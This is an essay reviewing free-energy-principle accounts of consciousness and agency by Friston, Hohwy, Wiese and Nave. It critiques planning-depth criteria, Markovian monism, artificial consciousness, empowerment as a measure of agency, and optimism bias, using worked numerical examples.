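Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, suggests that planning distinguishes conscious systems from other self-evidencing ones. He starts from the claim that anything that keeps returning to the same states is self-evidencing. This includes viruses, and he also describes natural selection as a process of inference, but he does not want to call either conscious. He therefore adds a condition he calls temporal thickness, which requires the system's model to cover the past and future as well as the present.

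Friston argues that because an action's consequences come after it, a system can infer them only if its model extends into the future, where different actions lead to different outcomes and the system has to select one. He concludes that consciousness is inference about one's own future. Viruses do not meet this condition because they respond only to the present. Natural selection does not meet it because it sorts organisms that already exist and does not compare imagined ones. Vegans, his example of conscious creatures, meet it because they can consider what would happen if they acted differently.

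Friston finds support in medicine. Unconscious people respond only with reflexes, as if their models had become as thin as a virus's, and researchers often study patients with minimal consciousness by asking them to imagine activities such as playing tennis. Limanowski and Friston (2018) specify in *‘Seeing the Dark’* that the degree of consciousness depends on how far ahead an agent plans, not on how many levels its perception has. The tennis studies support this only weakly, because they suggest that a patient who can imagine things on request is conscious, but not that one who cannot is unconscious. A person in severe pain may be unable to think beyond the present moment but is certainly conscious. Friston could answer that such a person still has the capacity to plan but is not using it.

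The condition may also be too broad. The simulated agents that crossed a grid without knowing their own actions compared up to 256 sequences of moves, but few people would call them conscious.

Friston also holds that consciousness requires self-consciousness, and that self-consciousness requires a model that can distinguish oneself from others. These claims imply that an animal that plans but cannot make this distinction is not conscious, although the argument from planning gives no reason to deny that it is.

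### Two descriptions of the same internal states

Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, start more generally, with anything that has a Markov blanket. They use "sentience" to mean only responsiveness to sensory impressions, and say explicitly that they do not mean the capacity for experience. Kagan and colleagues later used the word in much the same way for their cultured neurons.

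We can measure change in a thing's internal states in two ways. The "intrinsic" measure tracks how the probabilities of the internal states themselves change over time. The "extrinsic" measure tracks how far the beliefs encoded by those states move. Suppose an internal state encodes the mean of a Gaussian belief about temperature. If the belief has a standard deviation of 0.5, moving the mean by one degree covers a distance of 2. If the standard deviation is 2, the same movement covers a distance of only 0.5, because the beliefs before and after the move overlap much more.

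Friston, Wiese and Hobson resist calling one description physical and the other mental, because that would imply that everything with a Markov blanket has a mind. They note that we can ascribe to a lectern the belief that the best way to persist is to do nothing, although the lectern has no beliefs. Their own position, Markovian monism, holds that there is fundamentally only one kind of thing and one kind of irreducible property, and that if a system with a Markov blanket has mental properties, it has them partly because of its blanket.

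Several theories of mind are compatible with that position, including neutral monism, the view that reality is fundamentally neither mental nor physical. They reject neutral monism because it would mean that every system with a Markov blanket really represents probabilities and that single cells have minds. They prefer reductive materialism, which explains mental properties in terms of physical ones, but admit that they cannot conclusively rule out the alternatives.

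They also use planning to separate conscious systems from the rest, and propose measuring how far ahead a system looks by how long it takes to return to its steady state after a disturbance. A sea slug's gill-withdrawal reflex ends quickly, whereas people remain affected by their starting state for a long time and look as if they are pursuing long-term plans.

This measure doesn't distinguish slowness from foresight. In the core temperature example, suppose a person starts one unit too warm. After time t, the divergence between the distribution of possible temperatures and the steady state is −½ ln(1 − e^(−2t)). This is 0.073 nats after one unit of time and 0.001 after three, by which time the starting temperature has almost no influence. If everything happened a hundred times more slowly, that influence would last a hundred times longer, but the system wouldn't plan any further ahead.

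They suggest that it may be better to distinguish models that follow a single future, such as the simulated handwriting agent, from models that compare several futures and have to choose, such as the visual search agent.

They expect the difference between conscious and unconscious systems to be gradual in at least some cases, which would make "conscious" a vague word like "heap". Hohwy disagrees because he thinks that, although it may be hard to tell whether a patient is conscious, we are not inclined to call anyone's state indeterminate. If he is right, a quantity that increases smoothly, such as planning depth, cannot mark the boundary without a threshold, and nobody has proposed one.

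### Planning and the first-person perspective

Hohwy, in *Conscious self-evidencing* (2022), states that self-evidencing is not sufficient for consciousness, since on his view every self-organising system does it. He lists features of human experience and looks for kinds of self-evidencing that would explain them, without proposing a theory of consciousness. Most of his explanations rely on the agent comparing policies by what it expects to observe under each.

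Hohwy uses this to explain why experience has a first-person perspective. To predict what you would see from the window, your model has to place you there. He argues that comparing policies therefore requires an agent to represent itself as a single cause interacting with the world. The perspective becomes stronger in what he calls sophisticated inference, where the agent also predicts what it would come to believe. For example, before going to the window, you might consider how sure you would be about the burglar if you found no footprint.

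The fish is a problem for this argument and for Friston's. Strange particles can also score possible paths by expected free energy, yet Friston and colleagues allow that such a particle may believe that the best path just happens to it. Planning therefore requires a model of where the agent would be and what it would sense, but not necessarily a model of the agent as the one who chooses.

Hohwy's account is more convincing about how experience changes. When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people see the face for a while, then the house, then the face again, although neither picture changes. He explains that the brain expects the world to change, so it gradually loses confidence that the face is still there. To reduce its uncertainty, it gives more weight to input from the other eye, and the house appears. This explains why experience changes while the input stays the same,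 but not why seeing either picture is a conscious experience.

He also argues that experience is unified because one agent has one Markov blanket. Two streams of experience, he writes, would look more like two consciousnesses with two blankets. But blankets occur inside other blankets, from cells to whole bodies, so this argument implies that each person has many streams of experience.

Integrated information theory, a rival account of consciousness, avoids this by treating each experience as having definite borders. It starts from the apparent features of experience and infers what physical systems must be like to have them. Friston, Wiese and Hobson argue that the free energy principle matches most of these features but, unlike integrated information theory, allows Markov blankets at several scales at once.

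Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, derives the basic quantities of integrated information theory from a method for choosing the least committed distribution over paths, and uses this derivation to connect the theory mathematically with active inference. Kearney also cites an experiment on cultured neurons in which integrated information correlated at 0.879 with how far beliefs moved in response to input. The correlation would be relevant to consciousness only if integrated information is, and Kearney notes that the free energy principle includes no claims about the character of consciousness.

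Hohwy's most speculative proposal is that self-evidencing expresses the belief "I exist", and that this belief becomes less precise when self-evidencing goes badly. But a traveller who can't make sense of a foreign city feels confused about the city without feeling any less sure that they exist.

### Things that do not act

An inert particle has no active states, so it cannot have beliefs about its own actions and has no self under any of these proposals. Hohwy similarly writes that the processing in a system that only receives input could be fragmented, and that there would be little reason to think the system had a unified stream of experience or a first-person perspective.

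This may seem to keep the theory from implying panpsychism, the view that mental properties are fundamental and that even the smallest things have them. The worry is understandable because Friston and colleagues introduce their derivation with J. B. S. Haldane's prediction that science will find life or mind "at least in rudimentary form, all through the universe".

Excluding inert things blocks one argument for panpsychism, that everything that persists makes inferences and therefore has a mind. Strange particles are unpromising for panpsychists anyway, because such particles need negligible noise, which Friston and colleagues expect of large things. But none of this counts against panpsychism itself. Panpsychists don't base their claim that an electron has experience on anything it does, so they can agree that it has no self. Hohwy says it is not inconceivable that a wholly inactive system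 is conscious, though in a way very different from us.

Requiring active states also excludes very few systems, since even a thermostat turns on the heating and a bacterium swims towards food. The requirement therefore does not rule out biopsychism, the view that every self-organising system is conscious. To exclude bacteria, Friston and Hohwy need the further condition about planning.

Hohwy has a separate objection to both views. Their supporters have to bring in facts about how brains are organised to get from the rudimentary consciousness of simple things to human consciousness, and those facts then provide the whole explanation. Friston, Wiese and Hobson reject panpsychism because it treats mind as fundamental, which leaves nothing for Markov blankets to explain. Their argument is a good reason not to hold both views, but it does not show which one is false.

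### What a description of inference leaves out

These proposals describe what a system does, but none explains why doing it should feel like anything. David Chalmers named this the hard problem of consciousness. Philosophers often illustrate it with a zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. If zombies are possible, even a complete account of a person's inferences would leave their experience unexplained.

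Friston replies that an unconscious version of himself could not formulate the hard problem, because it could not entertain thought experiments. But a zombie has the same brain as the person it duplicates, so it would make the same plans and ask the same questions. The reply works only if considering what might happen is enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

Friston, Wiese and Hobson offer a subtler answer, suggesting that people who think they are imagining an unconscious duplicate may really be imagining a slightly different system. Adding a little structure never seems to make an unconscious system conscious, just as adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a collection into a heap, so it can look as if no amount of structure would be enough.

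This may explain why the border between conscious and unconscious systems is hard to find. But the analogy with a heap fails for exact duplicates, because many people think they can imagine an atom-for-atom copy of a person without experience, while nobody can imagine a grain-for-grain copy of a heap that isn't a heap.

Hohwy aims to explain features of experience such as its flow and its perspective. He thinks this is useful for understanding conditions such as delirium and dementia, whether or not anyone solves the hard problem. He does not claim to solve it himself, and he grants that a creature could conceivably self-evidence exactly as people do and have no experience.

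*Self-evidencing conscious experience and vicious circularity* raises a different objection. It traces the hard problem to the brain's habit of self-evidencing explanation, and argues that the resulting circularity is vicious and prevents anyone from proving that conscious experience exists. The paper is right that you cannot use a model that explains your experience to convince someone who doubts that you have any, just as you cannot use a burglar inferred from a footprint to prove that the footprint was there, but this does not show that the experience is absent.

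### Whether a simulation self-evidences

In *Artificial consciousness*, Wiese (2024) asks whether a computer running the same computations as a conscious organism would be conscious. Wiese assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness in living things, but argues that an artificial system might need something more, and uses the free energy principle to identify what that might be.

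The physical processes that keep an organism's surprisal low include those that keep it alive. If consciousness helps the organism survive, these include the processes that underlie consciousness. A description of the organism in terms of beliefs will then include whatever computations accompany consciousness. But that description averages over many neurons and leaves out physical detail, so a computer could carry out the same computations through very different physical processes.

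Wiese and Friston (2021) argued for distinguishing systems that are conscious from systems that only simulate conscious beings. Wiese thinks that how a system's parts affect each other could separate the two. In a conventional computer, memory and processor are separate, so one stored value can affect another only through the processor. In a brain, neurons act on each other directly. This criterion would exclude conventional computers however good their programs were, but Wiese says in a statement published by Ruhr University Bochum (2024) that artificial systems could in principle have the relevant characteristics.

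Wiese presents the causal difference only as a possible necessary condition for consciousness. The proposal needs further support, because someone who thinks computation is enough for consciousness will ask why it should matter that a value passes through a processor.

A simpler difference is that if a simulated animal starves, the computer keeps running. The food the simulated animal finds is therefore not evidence that the computer will persist, whereas in an organism the system that infers is also the one that survives. Simulating self-evidencing doesn't by itself make a computer self-evidencing, in the sense that involves an agent's own existence. Whether the computer could be conscious is a separate question, which *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* considers impossible to answer definitively for now because researchers disagree about what is minimally sufficient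 for consciousness. It adds that how people think about the possibility of conscious AI matters from the perspective of the AI systems themselves.

### Measuring agency

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, ask how to measure agency in AI systems, leaving consciousness aside. They require an agent's actions to be intentional (based on its beliefs and desires), rational (following from its model of the world) and explainable (traceable to the internal states that caused them). In an active inference agent, beliefs are estimates of hidden states and desires are preferred observations. The method comes from computational psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour and then look for the model settings that produce that behaviour.

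Their measure is empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. In a maze like Parr and Friston's, but with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, an agent that hasn't seen the cue expects the same even chance of cheese or shock from either arm. It can therefore distinguish only two kinds of action, and its empowerment is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Once it has seen the cue, its three actions lead to three different observations, and its empowerment rises to ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

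Wilson and colleagues altered the agent's model to produce versions with zero, intermediate and high agency. They conclude that as agents explore more to resolve ambiguity, people who want to control them will have to rely less on external restrictions and more on adjusting the agents' preferences.

Empowerment measures how much an agent can expect to influence what it observes, but not whether the agent represents itself as having that influence. A fish that believed the current carried it along could have the same empowerment as one that knew it was swimming, if both predicted the same observations for each movement. Active inference agents also meet the rationality criterion easily, because Wilson and colleagues attribute any odd behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model. Such an agent therefore always counts as rational by the standards of its own model.

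## Survival, truth and value in a self-evidencing agent

The argument from steady states does not settle which states count as an organism's own. Hohwy and the philosopher Kathryn Nave disagree about whether any set of states could define an organism. In *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026), Hohwy starts from what it means for something to exist and builds on this to explain decision, the self, value and meaning. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave argues that organisms survive by constantly rebuilding themselves, and that describing them as staying in likely states does not capture this.

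The International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind scheduled an online symposium on both books for 12 May 2026. Its announcement, *Double book symposium*, places Nave in the enactivist tradition, which holds that minds arise from the activity by which living things maintain themselves. It describes Hohwy's position as internalist and representationalist, meaning that a mind works from within a boundary by representing what lies outside.

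### From existing to deciding

Hohwy writes that his a priori case is only as strong as each of its steps. The first steps are roughly these:

1. To exist, a thing must keep to a limited range of states instead of dispersing through every state it could be in.
2. Those states define a model under which they are probable, so existing means keeping surprisal low and the evidence for the model high.
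3. Outside forces keep pushing the thing out of its range, so it must act to return.
4. An agent cannot calculate its surprisal directly, but it can calculate free energy, which bounds surprisal.
5. Therefore an agent that exists minimises free energy, and so gathers evidence for its own model.

The fourth step matters most to Hohwy because it lets an agent learn without a teacher. A program that learns from labelled pictures of dogs and sheep depends on someone who already knows which is which. Without labels, it is hard to say why taking a distant sheep for a dog is a mistake. On Hohwy's account, the mistake leads to worse predictions, since the agent expects barking and hears bleating. Free energy thus lets the agent assess its beliefs without an outside judge. But the agent can correct only the mistakes that affect what it senses. If the sheep wanders off in silence, the agent may go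 on believing it saw a dog.

Hohwy later applies the same reasoning to decisions. An ideal reasoner would compare every possible course of action, which nobody has time to do. An agent can instead start with a plan based on its model, try variations, and keep those it expects to reduce its uncertainty. He calls this inference to the best decision and compares it to climbing a hill. He concludes that people with different models can reach different decisions and all be rational.

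Hill-climbing may stop at the top of a small hill when there are higher ones. Similarly, a commuter who keeps adjusting their drive to work may find the fastest road without ever considering the train. Hohwy's account explains why the commuter settles on that road, but it gives no grounds for criticising the choice until the commuter's model includes the train.

### The power grid and the bacterium

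Nave (2022) attacks the first step in her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat*, by comparing a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, near Reading. The centre keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts. It lowers prices when supply exceeds demand, and when demand rises it calls on reserves such as water stored on a mountain in Snowdonia. It also uses forecasts to act before problems occur. The centre itself depends on keeping the grid running, because its backup generators would last for only a limited time in a blackout. If predicting and correcting disturbances were enough for having goals, the control centre would have goals.

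Nave thinks it has none. When the power fails, the control centre's silicon and copper remain intact, and it can resume when the power returns. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane break down unless its metabolism replaces them, and its metabolism depends on them. A bacterium that runs out of energy therefore falls apart for good. It needs to act to exist at all, not just to keep operating as the control centre does.

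Nave calls this arrangement constraint closure, an idea she takes from the theorists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy, as a membrane channels what enters a cell. Closure means that the constraints depend on one another, because each channels processes that help rebuild the others. Earlier theorists such as Robert Rosen and Stuart Kauffman had versions of the idea, according to Brain Inspired, a podcast that interviewed Nave about her book.

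Nave considers the free energy principle too general, because a pendulum also returns to its most likely state. Its supporters must then either treat purposes as a convenient way of talking or attribute them to pendulums. She also considers the principle too specific, because organisms replace their parts and change how those parts interact, so she thinks no equations written in advance can specify what an organism will be able to do. She doesn't reject predictive models of the brain. She thinks prediction helps organisms survive by helping them avoid threats, but that survival does not consist in prediction.

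Frozen embryos pose a problem for Nave's contrast. A human embryo can spend years in liquid nitrogen with its metabolism stopped and still develop after thawing, much as the control centre can restart after a blackout. Nave could answer that the cold only postpones decay, and that a thawed embryo must resume rebuilding itself or die. This is reasonable, but it makes the need for constant activity depend on temperature as well as on how the organism is organised.

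*First principles in the life sciences* (Colombo and Wright, 2018) notes that people have called the free energy principle a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. On Colombo and Wright's formulation, systems that minimise their free energy resist physical disintegration. Hohwy argues the converse, that systems that resist disintegration minimise their free energy. His argument therefore does not explain how organisms survive, and Williams made a similar objection about brains. Hohwy can also derive Colombo and Wright's claim by defining existence as staying in characteristic states, but the claim then does not explain what holds an organism together.

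### A caterpillar, a child and a stone

According to Penguin Random House's summary of *A Drive to Survive*, the principle's central claim is that a living system must consistently show the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive. Metamorphosis seems to violate this. Suppose an insect spends 20 days as a caterpillar, 10 in a chrysalis and 20 as a butterfly. A model based on its first 20 days gives flying a probability of zero. A model based on its whole life gives flying a probability of 0.4, but that probability is the same on day 5 as on day 45. A butterfly turning back into a caterpillar would not be surprising under this model.

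The path-based derivation avoids this problem because it assigns probabilities to whole histories, so it can make the usual order of events likely. But each insect goes through metamorphosis only once, so the probabilities must come from other insects of its species or from equations that already describe its development. Either way, the model describes caterpillars becoming butterflies but doesn't explain how the insect stays alive during the change.

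Growth raises the same issue in a milder form. Suppose babies weigh 9.5 kg on average at their first birthday, with a standard deviation of 1 kg. A baby that had stayed at its birth weight of 3.5 kg would be six standard deviations below the average, and its weight would have a surprisal 18 nats higher than that of the average weight. A healthy baby changes, and a doctor can recognise healthy growth from a growth chart because the chart is based on many earlier children.

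No such chart exists for new ways of living. Based on records of earlier humans, the eye movements of the first people who could read would have had almost no probability, yet reading did not endanger them. Hohwy could reply, correctly, that the states essential to survival, such as body temperature, stayed the same. But then the argument from existence would cover only a few bodily quantities, as his 2016 argument does, and he wants it to support an account of nearly everything people do.

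Nave can say that the caterpillar and the butterfly are one organism because the rebuilding never stopped. Her criterion works less well for a bacterium that divides in two. Both halves continue the process, so the criterion doesn't determine whether the original bacterium has survived. It is better for distinguishing living things from other things than for tracking a particular living thing through time.

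A stone lasts for millions of years without doing anything, and meets Hohwy's first two conditions better than any animal. His third condition can exclude it, because a stone does not act to restore itself. But the grid's control centre does act, and it plans ahead. Hohwy could add that the centre is not self-supervised, since engineers chose its target of 400 kilovolts. People did not choose their healthy temperature either, though, so whether missing the target harms the system itself would matter more than who set it. Nave's account explains that difference, and excludes both the stone and the control centre.

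### Dying for someone else

Suppose a parent can save a drowning child only at the cost of their own life. The parent's preferences give a probability of 0.90 to both surviving, 0.08 to only the child surviving and 0.02 to only the parent surviving. If the outcome of each choice is certain, its expected free energy is just the surprisal of that outcome under the parent's preferences. This is 2.53 for saving the child and 3.91 for staying on the bank, so the parent jumps in. (These preferences have to be about the state of the world rather than the parent's sensations, because a dead parent has none.)

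The mathematics therefore allows self-sacrifice, but only because of the numbers 0.08 and 0.02. If those numbers came from the parent's need to survive, they would be reversed. Gathering evidence for a model is not the same as surviving, because an agent can fulfil its model's predictions by an act that ends its life.

Hohwy asks whether self-evidencing is inherently egotistical. He argues that values and ethics cannot arise from self-evidencing itself, though it leaves room for them, and he emphasises the role of democratic discourse. This concession is sensible, but it limits his other claim that the fundamental outcome of action is to reduce uncertainty and that utility emerges from this. The parent is equally certain of the outcome either way, and chooses based on which outcome they prefer.

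Hohwy's account of the self explains more about the parent's motives. He identifies the self with the part of an agent's model that represents the internal causes of the agent's observations. People can shape who they are by acting in ways that provide evidence for this part of the model. Someone who wants to be brave can do something brave and then have a reason to believe they are brave. The parent might jump in because staying on the bank would contradict their idea of themselves as a parent.

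Self-sacrifice is also awkward for Nave, who argues that only systems with constraint closure have their own existence as a goal. She suggests that evolution, learning and social life could build on this goal to produce activities such as catching baseballs and dancing tangos. The same influences could produce a parent willing to die for a child, but that parent would then have a goal that conflicts with the original goal of continuing to exist.

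### Evidence that an agent produces for itself

An agent that acts to gather evidence for its own model can still discover that its beliefs are false, depending on how it acts. According to *What is mood?*, a brain can reduce prediction error by updating its expectations or by changing "the world or the way it is sampled". Sampling can show that a belief is false. For example, someone who suspects a burglar walked through the snow can look for a footprint and find none. Changing the world can produce the expected observation whether or not the belief is true, as it would if they pressed their own boot into the snow.

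Suppose you think there is a 0.7 probability that a new neighbour is friendly. You could watch the neighbour with a delivery driver. A friendly person would smile at the driver with probability 0.8, and an unfriendly one with probability 0.2. Or you could greet the neighbour warmly, in which case those probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.8. Watching gives you a 0.62 chance of seeing a smile and an expected 0.16 nats of information about whether the neighbour is friendly. Greeting gives you a 0.87 chance of a smile but only 0.01 nats.

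If you have no preference about what you see, watching has the lower expected free energy, at 0.53 against 0.68 for greeting. If you prefer to see a smile with probability 0.9, greeting has the lower value, at 0.38 against 0.78. The better choice switches from watching to greeting when that probability reaches about 0.65. Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, argue more generally that an agent often does better to confirm a biased belief than to look for evidence that might change it, because outcomes that differ from its preferences are penalised. The example suggests that this depends on how strong the preferences are.

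Greeting the neighbour doesn't distort your beliefs if you allow for the effect of your own warmth. A smile then raises the probability that the neighbour is friendly only from 0.70 to 0.72. If you forget that effect and treat the smile like one given to the driver, the probability rises to 0.90. An agent that has to infer its own actions from its senses could easily make this mistake. Keeping track of its actions prevents the false confidence, but the agent still learns very little if it only ever greets people.

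Fisher and Hohwy accept that such agents do not aim directly at truth. They need beliefs that fit together and predict their input, and an agent would have no reason to care if all its beliefs were false, as long as they kept working. But the world limits which predictions can succeed. If you expect to be drinking coffee and there is no coffee in the house, the prediction error will persist however confident you are. They also use an argument that philosophers use to defend science, that a theory's long success would be a miracle if it got nothing right about the world. They conclude that an agent that keeps succeeding must have a model that resembles the world to some degree.

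This argument supports only the beliefs that the agent's success depends on. Fisher and Hohwy's example is someone who enjoys their coffee despite wrongly believing that water temperature makes no difference to it. Another is the ventriloquist effect, in which a voice seems to come from an actor's mouth on the screen when it comes from a loudspeaker beside it. The false belief about the sound's source helps people follow the film. Success also looks more miraculous than it is when we see only the survivors. If 1,024 agents each guess at random between two options ten times, one will get all ten right on average.

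### Optimism and missed opportunities

Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Researchers have reported it in people and in many other animals, including rats, goats, bees and fish. Optimists maintain the bias by learning more from good news than from bad. Fisher and Hohwy cite studies that link optimism to higher salaries and less heart disease, although healthy and well-paid people also have more reason to be optimistic.

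They think optimism helps mainly because it gets agents to engage with the world. Suppose a foraging trip finds food with probability 0.2, and the food is worth ten times the effort. The trip is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.1. An animal that puts the chance at 0.05 stays at home and never learns that it was wrong. An animal that puts it at 0.5 goes out, finds less food than it expected and can correct its estimate.

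But an animal with the accurate estimate of 0.2 would also go out. Fisher and Hohwy suggest that optimism need not be irrational, because an optimist's model may treat missed opportunities as worse than failed attempts. But such an agent can have accurate beliefs about its chances, in which case it has no optimism bias by their own definition. This is easy to overlook because the theory represents both what an agent wants and what it expects as probabilities.

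Optimism can also do harm when the agent can do little about its situation. In one study that Fisher and Hohwy cite, optimists kept up a better immune response under brief stress, but did worse than pessimists when the stress lasted more than a week. Fisher and Hohwy attribute this to optimists continuing to engage with a problem they cannot solve.

They argue that every existing agent is an optimist. At the highest level of its model, an agent believes "I exist", which amounts to believing that the world offers it opportunities to keep gathering evidence of its own existence. They call this belief optimistic because physical disorder eventually destroys every organism. They predict that all active systems, perhaps including machine-learning agents, will show this bias, and that agents will update their beliefs more after gaining information than after losing it.

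Yet they also report that optimism is missing or reversed in several illnesses that shorten life. People with those illnesses exist, so existing does not require the bias that psychologists measure. Fisher and Hohwy could reply that a deeper optimism remains even in a pessimist, but that deeper optimism would not explain why most people and animals show the everyday kind.

### When confidence changes the odds

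Some beliefs help make themselves true. Suppose a hiker has to jump across a stream, and hesitation shortens the jump. If the hiker believes the chance of success is b, the actual chance is 0.5 + 0.4b. The average surprisal in the table measures how badly the hiker's expectations fit the results over many jumps.

| Confidence | Actual chance of success | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
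| 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The only accurate level of confidence is 0.83, but evidence for the hiker's expectations is highest at 0.94. This is because the extra confidence makes the expected outcome happen more often, which outweighs the greater surprise when a jump fails. If each fall carries some risk of death, complete certainty gives the hiker the best chance of survival.

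Experience would normally pull an overconfident hiker back towards accuracy. Suppose the hiker's confidence moves a small fraction of the way towards one after each success, and the same fraction of the way towards zero after each failure. It will settle at around 0.83. To stay near 0.94, the hiker has to learn about 2.2 times as much from a success as from a failure. Psychologists find this kind of uneven learning in optimists.

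Hohwy maintains that accurate representation is compatible with the pragmatic, self-serving side of self-evidencing. The two do coincide when belief has no effect on the outcome. If the stream has frozen and the ice holds with probability 0.83 whatever the hiker thinks, then 0.83 is both the accurate belief and the one with the lowest average surprisal. Any extra confidence can only lead the hiker onto ice they should have avoided.
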